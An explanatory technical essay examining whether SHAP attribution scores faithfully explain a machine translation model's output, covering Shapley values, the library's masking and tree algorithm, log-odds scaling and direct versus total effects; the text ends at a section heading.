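# Does SHAP faithfully explain why a translation model produced its output?

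## What does it mean to ask whether SHAP explains a translation faithfully?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, and a software library, for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. It gives each part of a model's input a number that is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In machine translation, the input is the source sentence, and its parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SHAP scores the source tokens separately for each token of the translation. Developers use such scores to debug models and to decide when to trust them, so it matters whether the scores are accurate.

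*Machine Translation Explanations*, a demonstration page for the SHAP library, applies SHAP to an openly available English-to-Spanish model. The English sentence begins "Transformers have rapidly become the model of choice for NLP problems" and then mentions the older networks that transformers replaced. (A transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models, and NLP is natural language processing.) The model's translation begins "Los transformadores se han convertido rápidamente en el modelo de elección". Here are some of the scores.

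| Spanish token | Notable scores on English tokens |
|---|---|
| Los | ers 5.11, Transform 1.97, have 1.90 |
| transformador | Transform 7.26, ers 4.40 |
| es | nothing above 0.02; Transform −0.17 |
| rápidamente | rapidly 12.24 |
| elección | choice 13.19, model 3.68, of 2.76, the comma −3.55 |

The model splits "Transformers" into "Transform" and "ers", and it writes "transformadores" as "transformador" plus "es". SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, a companion page on summarization, describes the scores as being on the scale of log odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log odds are 0 when a token's probability is 0.5 and about 2.2 when it is 0.9. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7, so a score of 5.11 multiplies them by about 166.

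Much of this looks right. The English has no article, but Spanish needs one. "Los" is plural, and its highest score is on "ers", the piece that contains the plural *s*. In the French half of the demonstration, "Transformers" is split into "Trans", "former" and "s", and the highest score for "Les", 2.36, is on the "s" alone. A reader would naturally conclude that the model produced a plural article because the English noun is plural.

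Other rows don't match what a reader would expect. Every part of the English scores close to zero for the Spanish plural ending "es", though a human translator would surely write it because the English is plural. The comma after "problems" apparently counts heavily against "elección" ("choice"), which grammar gives no reason to expect. A reader who treats the "Los" row as insight and the comma as noise is judging the scores by whether they fit what the reader already believed. To judge them better, the reader needs to know what they measure.

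### How the model writes a sentence

A translation model does not pick a whole sentence in one go. It assigns probabilities to the next token, over and over, and the probability of the full translation is the product of those steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here x is the source, y is the translation, and y with the subscript <t is the target prefix, the part of the translation already written when the model chooses token t. The probability of "transformador" is conditional on the English sentence and "Los", and that of "es" is conditional on the English sentence and "Los transformador". Few other Spanish continuations are likely after "Los transformador", which probably explains the empty row in the table. How much a source token matters therefore depends on both the target token being explained and the prefix before it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution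 Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) give this dependence as a reason why translation is harder to explain than ordinary classification.

The model in the demonstration has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each source token into a vector that also includes information from the rest of the sentence, both before and after that token. The decoder then produces the translation from left to right. At each step, it uses the target prefix and the source to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws on the source through cross-attention, a learned weighting over the encoder's vectors.

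Large language models translate without a separate encoder or cross-attention. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this decoder-only design with the encoder-decoder one. In a decoder-only model, one large network reads the prompt (say, an instruction to translate into Spanish), the source and the translation so far as a single sequence. With the usual causal attention, every source and target token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, as *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) explains. So the vector at "Transform" cannot reflect the "ers" that follows, whereas in an encoder it can.

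The product formula still applies to a prompted decoder-only model, but every step is also conditional on the prompt. Because the instruction, source and prefix form one input sequence, the analyst has to choose which of them to score. Luo and colleagues describe the field's attention as having largely moved to these models. The SHAP demonstration and the experiments of Nourbakhsh and colleagues both use encoder–decoder models.

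### Dividing the credit

An attribution is a list of numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define each contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents absence. They base this on how people ordinarily assign blame. Someone who blames a fall on the ice has in mind the same pavement without ice. The baseline for a photograph can be a black image, but it is much less obvious what input should represent an empty sentence for a translation model.

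Given some way to represent absence, the division itself follows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. There are n players, and a value function v gives the payoff v(S) that any group S can achieve without the others. Let the players join one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in payoff at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is that credit averaged over all n! orders:

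$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n−|S|−1)! ways, so the product of these two numbers is divided by n!, the total number of orders. For a translation, the players are the source tokens, and v(S) is the log odds of one target token when the model receives only the tokens in S, with a stand-in masking the others.

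A source of two tokens is enough to see it work. Suppose the log odds of some target token are −2 with both source tokens hidden, 1 with only A visible, −1 with only B visible, and 4 with both. (As probabilities, that is 0.12, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.98.)

| Order of appearance | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| B, then A | 4 − (−1) = 5 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |
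| Average | 4 | 2 |

A gets a score of 4 and B gets 2, which sum to 6, the difference between −2 and 4. A's score does not equal the effect of any single change to the input. Revealing A on its own raises the log odds by 3, and hiding it in the complete sentence lowers them by 5.

A simpler alternative to averaging is to hide each token once and record the drop. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) compares the two approaches. In this example, hiding one token at a time would give A 5 and B 3, a total of 8 when there were only 6 to share out. The method does worse when two tokens carry the same information and either would suffice. Hiding either one then changes nothing, so both get zero, even though the output needed one of them. Shapley values give both the same non-zero score.

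Shapley's argument for the formula was that nothing else meets a short list of reasonable conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change, so Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full set of players and ∅ the empty one.
- Symmetry: if v(S∪{i}) = v(S∪{j}) for every group S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Interchangeable players get equal scores.
- Null player: if v(S∪{i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
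- Linearity: φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w). Scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores.

Shapley's original list has three conditions, according to Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value*. Shapley stated efficiency, the condition that the players' shares add up to the full payoff, for any group that produces that payoff without help from outsiders. Adding a useless player to such a group doesn't change its total, so that player's share must be zero. The null-player condition therefore follows from efficiency and doesn't need a separate entry.

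The scores for "Los", including a small one for the end of the sentence, sum to about 8.3. By efficiency, the odds of "Los" are therefore roughly 4,000 times higher with the English sentence visible than with all of it masked. If v were a log-probability, then by linearity a reader could add up a source token's scores across a fixed translation to get its score for the whole translation, because the logarithm of the product above is a sum. Log odds do not combine that way, so a total across the Spanish tokens is not a score for the whole translation.

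Lundberg and Lee extended the rule to machine learning in general. They treat an explanation as a very simple model, φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, where φ₀ is the base value when nothing about the input is known, φᵢ is the score of part i, and zᵢ is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is absent. They require the scores to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's actual output, which is efficiency again. Missingness means that an absent part scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a part's contribution stays the same or grows whatever else is present, its score must not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. For v(S), Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the parts in S, and they offer several ways to approximate it because exact computation is hard.

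This uniqueness theorem holds for a given value function v, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. Somebody has to decide beforehand what "the model's output with only these tokens present" means. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call the Shapley conditions axioms of faithful interpretation, with some justification, since a token that never affects the output, whatever else is hidden, should score zero. But the guarantees are about v. If v misrepresents the model, perhaps because the model handles sentences with missing tokens badly, the scores still satisfy the axioms but divide up the wrong quantity.

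### Convincing and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping two terms from earlier work separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a tool highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task as a result, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

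Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because an explanation has to be right about the model's mistakes too, and such keys reflect what the model *should* have done. They name the original SHAP paper among the works that blur the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. This criticism has some basis, since Lundberg and Lee cite user studies to present better agreement with human intuition as an advantage of their method, and that agreement makes an explanation more plausible without showing that it is faithful.

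This mistake is especially easy to make with translation, because anyone who knows both languages can match "choice" to "elección" on their own. Ferrando's 2021 survey, *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, describes word alignment as a common way to evaluate attributions. Human annotators mark which source words correspond to which target words, and researchers check whether the attribution scores match. Nourbakhsh and colleagues object that these alignments only approximate what happens in a translation model.

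The "Los" row shows that agreement with intuition is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because people would have accepted more than one result. The top score fell on "ers", which seemed plausible because the *s* marks the plural. A top score on "have" would also have seemed plausible, because "have" rather than "has" marks a plural subject too.

We can judge SHAP's faithfulness by degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation method, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. More exact definitions of faithfulness belong with the tests that use them, but even the rough definition leaves open what the explanation should be faithful to.

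### Four questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why the model wrote "Los" could be asking any of these:

- Which source tokens did the probability of "Los" depend on?
- What change to the English would have led to a different Spanish word?
- What did the network compute internally on the way to "Los"?
- Why did the decoding procedure settle on this Spanish sentence and no other?

SHAP's scores bear most directly on what the probability depended on, but they explain it relative to a baseline that the asker may not have had in mind. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says that Shapley values answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", that is, why the model gave this output instead of the average one. It warns that the average may match no situation that anyone would expect. With masking, the baseline is the output for an actual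 input, a blank one. Someone asking about "Los" is more likely to want to know why the model wrote it instead of the singular "El" than why its probability differs from the one for a blank input. Scores for "Los" alone don't explain that choice, which calls for a contrastive explanation, one that names the alternative. The Shapley formula can provide one if v is the log-probability of "Los" minus that of "El".

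*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that Shapley values have no obvious counterfactual interpretation, and do not show a user what to change to get a different output. In the two-token game, for example, the score of 4 matched neither the effect of revealing A nor the effect of hiding it. Log odds can also fall a long way without changing the output. A token whose log odds fall from 8 to 3 still has a probability of 95%, and the model still writes it. Masking "ers" is also a different edit from making the English singular, so the way to find out what the model writes for "The transformer has rapidly become" is to translate that text.

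The decoding procedure is separate from the token probabilities. Encoder–decoder models of the 2010s typically used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best of the results, and repeats until the leading candidate is complete. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how often beam search finds the translation to which the model gives the highest probability. They built an exact search and ran it on 2,169 English–German test sentences. Beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of them.

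For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. Exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU (a measure, out of 100, of overlap with a human reference translation), while beam search scored 30.3. So for about half the test set, the model gave the reasonable German output a lower probability than an empty string, and beam search produced the German only because it never compared the two. A larger model ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

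*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) adds that the most probable translation is often barely more probable than many others. These are older models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But the explanation is incomplete whatever the percentages are, because scores for how the source supported each token of the output leave out how the search arrived at that output.

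That leaves the inside of the network, which some methods do use. Ferrando describes layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output value back through each layer to the input tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe ALTI+, which tracks the contributions of the source and target prefix through the layers of a translation model. A few SHAP methods also use the layers as a shortcut, including Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the original paper. The version that the library applies to translation does not use the layers. It hides source tokens, records the resulting log odds, and calculates its scores from them.

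Two models with the same log odds on every masked version of a sentence therefore get the same SHAP scores for it, even if they compute those log odds differently. For example, one model might detect that the subject is plural, keep track of that, and choose the article to agree, while the other might have memorised that sentences starting with this word start with "Los" in Spanish.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it because attribution should credit an output to the inputs, regardless of how the model computes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, confirm that SHAP has it. There is also an argument for requiring it based on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models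 make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, any method that explained two identically behaving models differently would be unfaithful.

Two sorting programs can return the same list every time, one by merging halves and the other by swapping neighbours, and few programmers would say that they work the same way. SHAP's invariance to such differences is a strength for anyone who wants to know what the probability of "Los" depended on, but it means that even exact scores don't show how the network arrived at that probability.

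The guarantee is also limited to models that agree on masked sentences as well as complete ones. Two models could give identical probabilities for every complete sentence, differ only on masked ones, and get different SHAP scores for "Los". Whether this makes SHAP unfaithful under the Model Assumption depends on whether masked sentences count as inputs. Nearly all the inputs in SHAP's computation are masked. The demonstration's twenty source tokens can be visible or hidden in a little over a million combinations, and only one of these is the complete sentence.

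## What does the SHAP library compute when it is given a translation model?

By default, the SHAP library runs the translation model on at most 500 masked versions of a sentence, which it chooses using a tree of neighbouring tokens. It doesn't apply the full Shapley formula to text because running the model on a million masked versions of one sentence would take far too long. The library's scores are similar to Shapley values, and how similar depends partly on a setting that differs between the Spanish and French halves of the demonstration.

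### From one translation to a table of scores

A developer can give the library a model and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and leave everything else at its default. The demonstration does this with models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. For such models an older copy of the source code, SHAP's *_explainer.py*, sets up the following steps:

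1. The model translates the complete source once, and the library keeps that translation.
2. The library hides some of the source tokens and puts "..." in their place. A run of neighbouring hidden tokens becomes a single "...".
3. The model scores the kept translation against the masked source by teacher forcing. At each position it receives the original earlier target tokens, whatever it would now prefer to write, and assigns a probability to the original next token.
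4. The library converts each of those probabilities to log odds.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 with other tokens hidden, the library divides the total change in log odds among the source tokens.

If only "model" and "choice" were visible, the demonstration's source would read "... model ... choice ...". When everything is hidden, the source becomes a single "...", which serves as the baseline. The model receives the same "..." whether it replaces one token or ten.

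For each masked version of the source sentence, the library computes how probable the original translation would be, without generating a new one. One pass of teacher forcing scores every target token at once, so the same masked sentences can be used to explain "Los", "elección" and every other token. Developers can also supply a translation to score, such as a human translation or an alternative that the model did not output.

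The current documentation matches most of this. SHAP's page on teacher forcing describes the same conversion to log odds and covers both encoder–decoder and decoder-only models. The stand-in for hidden tokens can vary, however. According to SHAP's page on masking text, a masking component built separately uses the tokenizer's own mask token if it has one and "..." otherwise. The older source code overrides this for text-generating models and always uses "...". In a current example with the language model GPT-2, SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, the developers set both the "..." and the merging of neighbouring gaps by hand. Two people can therefore run SHAP on the same model with different stand-ins and get different scores. The library's version can also matter, since SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a fix to text masking with certain tokenizers in version 0.45.0, from March 2024.

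Step 2 can also change tokens that it doesn't hide, because by default the masking component returns text, which the tokenizer then splits again. For example, the French model's tokenizer splits "Transformers" into "Trans", "former" and "s". Hiding "former" leaves something like "Trans...s", which the tokenizer may not split back into "Trans" and "s".

The value function is also simpler than the expected output that Lundberg and Lee use in the general theory. The text component produces one masked string for each set of hidden tokens, and v(S) is the log odds that the model returns for that string. Lee (2022) explains in lecture slides on SHAP that computing the expected output requires filling in the hidden features in every possible way, running the model on each version, and weighting the results by how likely each filling is given the visible features. For "the model of ___ for NLP problems",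 that would mean averaging over all the words that might plausibly go in the gap.

### How the tree cuts the cost

The library arranges the source tokens in a binary tree. The whole sentence is at the top and splits into two groups of neighbouring tokens. Each group splits in two again, down to single tokens.

The top split is the two-token game with the left and right groups in place of A and B. The library then splits the left group in the same way, once with the right group hidden and once with it visible, and averages the results. Each further level doubles the number of combinations of hidden and visible groups under which the library has to split a group.

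Suppose four tokens form two pairs, "Transform" with "ers" and "have" with "rapidly". There are 16 ways to hide or show four tokens, and the tree method uses 12 of them. It skips the four in which each pair has one token visible and one hidden, such as showing only "Transform" and "have", because it splits a pair only while the other pair is entirely visible or entirely hidden.

That saves only four runs here, but the saving grows quickly. Splitting a group at depth d (the whole sentence has depth 0) takes two new model runs in each of 2ᵈ surroundings. For n tokens in a perfectly balanced tree, the sum over all groups is

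$$\sum_{d=0}^{\log_2 n-1}2^{d}\cdot 2^{d+1}=\frac{2(n^2-1)}{3}$$

plus two runs for the blank and complete sentences. Sixteen tokens need 172 runs, where the full formula needs 65,536. Thirty-two tokens need 684, where the full formula needs about 4.3 billion. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost, which is what SHAP's documentation means by a quadratic running time.

The documentation assumes that the tree is balanced. If every split removed just one token from the rest, the method would visit all 2ⁿ versions and save no computation. Trees for real sentences fall between these two extremes.

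### Owen values or Winter values?

The same documentation calls the results "the Owen values from game theory". Fulop (2024), who contributed code to the library, argues in a master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that this is the wrong name. The Owen value (from 1977) uses a single layer of predefined groups of players and averages only over the orders in which each group's members arrive together. The Winter value (from 1989) allows groups within groups, to any depth, and the members of every group at every level must arrive together. SHAP's tree has many layers, so its scores are Winter values, for the special case in which every group splits in two.

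With two pairs of tokens, the Shapley value averages over 24 orders of arrival, and the Owen and Winter values average over 8. The Owen and Winter values are the same here because the tree has only one layer of grouping, but they differ in a longer sentence with more layers. The library's developers seem to have accepted this distinction, because a newer notebook, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, uses "Winter values" for what it also calls recursive Owen values. The main documentation page still uses the old name.

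Under either name, the result is not the ordinary Shapley value. Fulop gives an example with three features, where the output needs the third feature and at least one of the first two. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Grouping the first two features changes the scores to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the group and the third feature now count as two equally necessary players. Fulop prefers the grouped scores as more intuitive. They still meet the efficiency and null-player conditions, but symmetry now holds only for players in matching positions in the tree, so two interchangeable tokens in different groups can get different scores.

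The two kinds of score are identical for linear models, according to the documentation. Fulop compared them on a model of Californian house prices with eight input features and found them close for most of 100 examples. For each feature, the method includes the change with all the other features hidden and the change with all of them visible. These two changes don't always bound the feature's score, although the notebook gives this as the reason for the closeness. In Fulop's own three-feature example, revealing the first feature alone changes nothing because the third is missing, and hiding it from the complete input changes nothing because the second can replace it. Both changes are zero, but the score is 1/4. The house-price result can't be assumed to hold for other models, and a sentence of twenty tokens that depend on one another is a much harder case.

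The tree's shape influences the scores, but the tree follows the order of the text more than its syntax. In the French demonstration, for example, it groups "become" with "the", although "the" belongs grammatically with "model".

### Why "become the" has one score

In SHAP's French demonstration, the score for "devenus" ("become") appears as "4.845 / 2" over the two tokens "become the". The "/ 2" means the pair has a joint score of 4.845 and each token gets half.

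The probable cause is the limit on model runs. In an older copy of the tree algorithm's source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500. The algorithm keeps a queue of groups to split and takes those with the largest effect on any target token first. Deeper groups tend to come last because they are tested in many surroundings, each of which carries little weight in the average. When the runs are used up, the code divides the credit of any group still in the queue equally among its tokens. The French model's source text has 23 tokens, including the end-of-sentence marker. A tree as even as possible would need 396 runs, but every group one level deeper than that adds another 64, so an uneven tree can easily exceed 500.

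Equal shares are therefore only a convention, and they can be badly wrong. Both demonstrations contain the target tokens "N" and "LP", copied from "NLP" in the source. In the Spanish one, where the algorithm finished every split, the target "LP" gets 11.55 from the source token "LP" and 0.23 from "N". In the French one, the two source tokens share 12.05 for the target "LP", so each is assigned about 6.02. The models are different, but it seems very unlikely that the French one relied equally on "N" and "LP" to copy "LP".

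The same rule gives "become" a score of 1.83 for the French article "le", though most of that score surely belongs to "the". For the Spanish article "el", "the" scores 1.93 and "become" scores −0.90.

Since all target tokens share one queue, a pair left unsplit is unsplit in every row. A reader who sees the "/ 2" can treat the number as a score for the pair. The exported raw numbers show only two equal scores, so anyone using them should raise the limit and rerun the explanation before interpreting them.

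### The setting in the Spanish demonstration

The Spanish half of the demonstration passes the library an extra argument, fixed_context=1, which the French half doesn't. With this argument, the algorithm splits each group only once, with everything outside the group visible, instead of averaging over different surroundings. The Spanish model's source has 21 pieces, so it needs only 42 runs.

At the bottom of the tree, this amounts to hiding one token in an otherwise complete sentence and recording the drop. As in the two-token game, such drops don't add up to the total change. The code corrects the sum by working out a surplus for every group and taking it back in equal parts from all the tokens in that group. Written out, the score of token i is

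$$\text{score}_i=\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]-\sum_{G\ni i}\frac{I_G}{|G|}$$

where G runs over all the groups that contain i, |G| is the number of tokens in the group, and the surplus for a group with halves L and R is

$$I_G=v(N)-v(N\setminus L)-v(N\setminus R)+v(N\setminus G)$$

With only two tokens, this reproduces the Shapley values, but with three it can fail to. Suppose a target token's log odds rise by 6 if tokens A and C are both visible and don't change otherwise, so B is irrelevant. Suppose also that the tree groups A with B.

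| Token | Default setting | Drop when hidden | fixed_context=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The drops add up to 6 more than the total, so the code subtracts 2 from each token's score, including B's. B never affects the output, but it ends up with a negative score. This breaks the null-player condition, which was the best reason for calling the Shapley conditions axioms of faithful interpretation.

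Something like this seems to have happened in the Spanish row for "elección" ("choice"). The source tokens "Transform", "ers", "have", "N" and "LP" have nothing in common and no obvious bearing on the word, but all five score between −0.66 and −0.75. Subtracting the same amount from the score of every token in a large group would produce this pattern. In the French row for "choix", none of the corresponding tokens scores below −0.3.

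The comma's −3.55 for "elección" is several times larger than those deductions, so they can explain only part of it. Either hiding the comma makes "elección" more likely, or the comma sits in a small group with a large surplus. The demonstration prints only the final scores, without the drops and surpluses used to compute them, so its output doesn't show which explanation is right.

A comparison with the French half suggests how much the setting may matter.

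| | Spanish, fixed_context=1 | French, default |
|---|---|---|
| Word for "rapidly": sum of all scores | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Score of "rapidly" | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Score of "have" | −1.1 | 2.8 |
| Word for "choice": sum of all scores | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Score of "choice" | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Score of the comma | −3.6 | 0.05 |

The sums depend only on the complete and blank sources, so the setting can't affect them, and they are close in the two languages. The individual scores differ much more. In the Spanish rows, the obvious English word gets more than the entire sum, and other tokens' negative scores offset the excess. In the French rows, the neighbouring words get part of the sum. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the Spanish scores were mostly single-token drops, because in a nearly complete sentence only "choice" can supply the meaning of "elección". The difference might also come from the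 models themselves. Running the Spanish example again without the argument would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that, the clean Spanish scores for "rapidly" and "choice" shouldn't count as typical SHAP output.

The default has changed over the years. An error message on an old documentation page, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, shows that an early version of the code hard-coded the value 1. In the later copy the default is full averaging, but a disabled line next to it would have chosen 1 for text, with the comment "we err on the side of speed for text models". The current documentation gives the default as "auto", which meant full averaging in that copy. When reading a published SHAP explanation of a text model, it is worth checking which setting produced it.

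### How much is 13 on the log-odds scale?

A score of 13.2 multiplies the odds by more than half a million, but it may barely change the probability, because log odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. For example, a rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.99999 adds about 9.3 to the log odds, but the model would almost certainly have written the token anyway, and a reader would notice no difference in the translation. The same increase in log odds would raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.53, making it more likely than not.

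By the same arithmetic, the comma's −3.55 could stand for a fall from 0.99999 to about 0.9997 or from 0.5 to less than 0.03.

To know which case applies, a reader needs the log odds for either the baseline or the complete source. The GPT-2 example includes both, and although GPT-2 isn't a translation model, the arithmetic is the same. The prompt is about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns. It ends with "living in a", and the explained next word is "cave". The log odds of "cave" rise from −12.57 with the prompt hidden to −2.91 with all of it visible, a total gain of about 9.7. Its probability rises from roughly 0.0000035 to 0.05, so a word can have a large total gain and still be unlikely.

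The library's source code describes log odds as more naturally additive than probabilities, which can't go above 1. If a token already has a probability of 0.98, further evidence can barely raise it, so a second source token that supports it equally well seems to contribute almost nothing if it is added last. Log odds can still show the second token's effect, but they also give a lot of weight to differences between "very likely" and "nearly certain".

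Readers can't avoid this by converting each score to a probability. In a GitHub discussion, slundberg (2018), the account of SHAP's first author, explained that a nonlinear transformation of the output changes the scores in subtle ways, so they can't be transformed one at a time. As an approximation, slundberg suggested converting the baseline and the final output, then multiplying all the scores by the same factor so that they add up to the new difference. This keeps the ranking of the source tokens. A fresh computation with probabilities as the value function could rank them differently, because a masked sentence that lowers a token's probability from 0.99999 to 0.9 would count much less than one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1. On the log-odds scale, the first fall is larger, at about 9.3 compared with 4.4.

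### Other methods called SHAP

Several algorithms have SHAP in their names, and papers often report results for "SHAP" without further detail. Three matter for language models.

| Method | What the model receives | How the scores arise |
|---|---|---|
| Tree method, the library's default for text | Text with groups of neighbouring tokens hidden | Averages over the splits of a tree (Winter values) |
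| KernelSHAP | Inputs with any combination of parts hidden | A weighted linear regression that estimates Shapley values |
| GradientSHAP | Numerical inputs part of the way between a baseline and the real input | Averages of the output's gradients |

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the original paper, hides parts of the input in many sampled combinations. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present, weighting the combinations so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. It doesn't use a tree, so it does try combinations like "Transform" and "have" without their partners. Its estimates vary with the sample unless it runs through every combination. According to the documentation of shapr, an R package, KernelSHAP also assumes that the features are independent, but the words in a sentence are not.

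A language model first turns each token into a vector, and GradientSHAP works on those vectors, so it never produces a sentence with gaps. It picks random points between a baseline and the actual input, measures how fast the output changes as the vectors change at each point (the gradient), multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and averages the results. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas the other two methods need only its outputs. If replacing words with "..." turned out to confuse translation models, that would be a problem for the library's default method but not for GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP would have a different problem, because points between two word vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

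Fulop's thesis shows that such differences can reverse a conclusion about SHAP. Researchers had published several ways to hide a model's bias from SHAP, but Fulop found that they had been tested only on other SHAP algorithms, not on the tree method. Fulop repeated a 2020 attack using data about criminal defendants in Florida. The model based its predictions entirely on race, except when it detected the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, for which it gave unbiased predictions. KernelSHAP attributed the predictions to several other features and missed the bias. The tree method exposed the bias by giving race a high score, though it also gave large scores to some irrelevant features. Fulop warns that this was only one attack and that the result doesn't guarantee protection against others. The data were also tables rather than text. Still, a study of KernelSHAP alone would have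 concluded that SHAP fails here, which would have been wrong for the library's default text method.

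## What do the scores miss when the earlier translated words are held fixed?

When the earlier translated tokens are held fixed, SHAP's scores for a token leave out any influence the source had on it through those earlier tokens. A clear case in SHAP's Spanish demonstration is "es", the ending that makes "transformadores" plural. The English token "ers", which contains the plural, scores 5.11 for "Los" but −0.11 for "es". Every source token scores close to zero for "es", and the furthest from zero is "Transform", at −0.17.

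The whole row adds up to about −0.37, so the odds of "es" were roughly 1.4 times higher when the source was only "...". This is probably because the decoder received the prefix "Los transformador" either way, and a noun after a plural article needs a plural ending. The demonstration doesn't test this, but anyone with the model could by changing "Los" to "El" in the prefix and scoring "es" again.

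Two other rows fit this reading. For the plural verb "han" ("have"), "ers" scores −0.28, although the verb is plural only because its subject is. (Some of the 6.02 for "have" may be for number, since a singular subject would take "has".) By contrast, the prefix does not settle whether "recurrentes" gets its last "s". After "modelos de red neuronal recurrente", the adjective could stay singular and describe the network, or become plural and describe the models. The source does matter here, and "models" scores 1.06.

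### Direct and total effects

Let x be the source, x′ a changed version of it, and y the translation that the model wrote for x. The direct effect of the change on target token t is the difference it makes while the prefix stays frozen:

$$D_t=\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')$$

where ℓ is the log odds. The total effect also includes what the change does to the prefix. If the model draws each token at random from its probabilities, the chance that some token w appears at position t is a sum over every prefix it might write:

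$$P_t(w\mid x)=\sum_{y_{<t}}p(y_{<t}\mid x)\,p(w\mid y_{<t},x)$$

and the total effect is P_t(w | x) − P_t(w | x′). The source appears twice in the sum, once in the probability of the prefix and once in the probability of the next token. Freezing the prefix removes its influence on the prefix.

The direct and total effects can be very different, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the model starts with "Los" with probability 0.98 when the English is plural and 0.05 when it is singular, and otherwise starts with "El". It then always writes "transformador". Suppose also that "es" follows "Los transformador" with probability 0.99 and "El transformador" with probability 0.01, whatever the English is. Changing the English from plural to singular then has no direct effect on the probability of "es", but its total effect is to lower that probability from 0.97 to 0.06.

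Real translations rarely line up this neatly. A new translation may move the noun or use a different word for it, so it is usually easier to check both translations for a property of the whole output, such as whether the noun is plural.

The total effect of a small change to the source can be drastic. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) removed a few letters from an English sentence about Republicans Abroad ("ar not runing a simila election"). The Chinese translation had been good, but the new one was about administrators' right to delete comments. Such collapses were uncommon. From 50,000 seed sentences, misspellings produced 623 clear cases, stray capitals produced 270, and an extra token at the start produced 1,307. Scoring the original Chinese against the misspelled English would show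 its tokens becoming less likely, but not that the model now wrote about comment moderation.

SHAP's default measures only direct effects because it uses teacher forcing with the same translation for every masked version of the source. Some users want exactly that. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* asks which nationality in "I know many people who are [target]" would make "vodka" likely in "They love their vodka!" The user chose both sentences, so there is nothing to regenerate. Direct effects also suit a human translator who has typed half a sentence and wants to know where the suggested next word came from. They also show at which step the source directly affected the translation, which was "Los" in the demonstration. But they don't show what the model would have written if the English had been different.

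### What adding up the scores recovers

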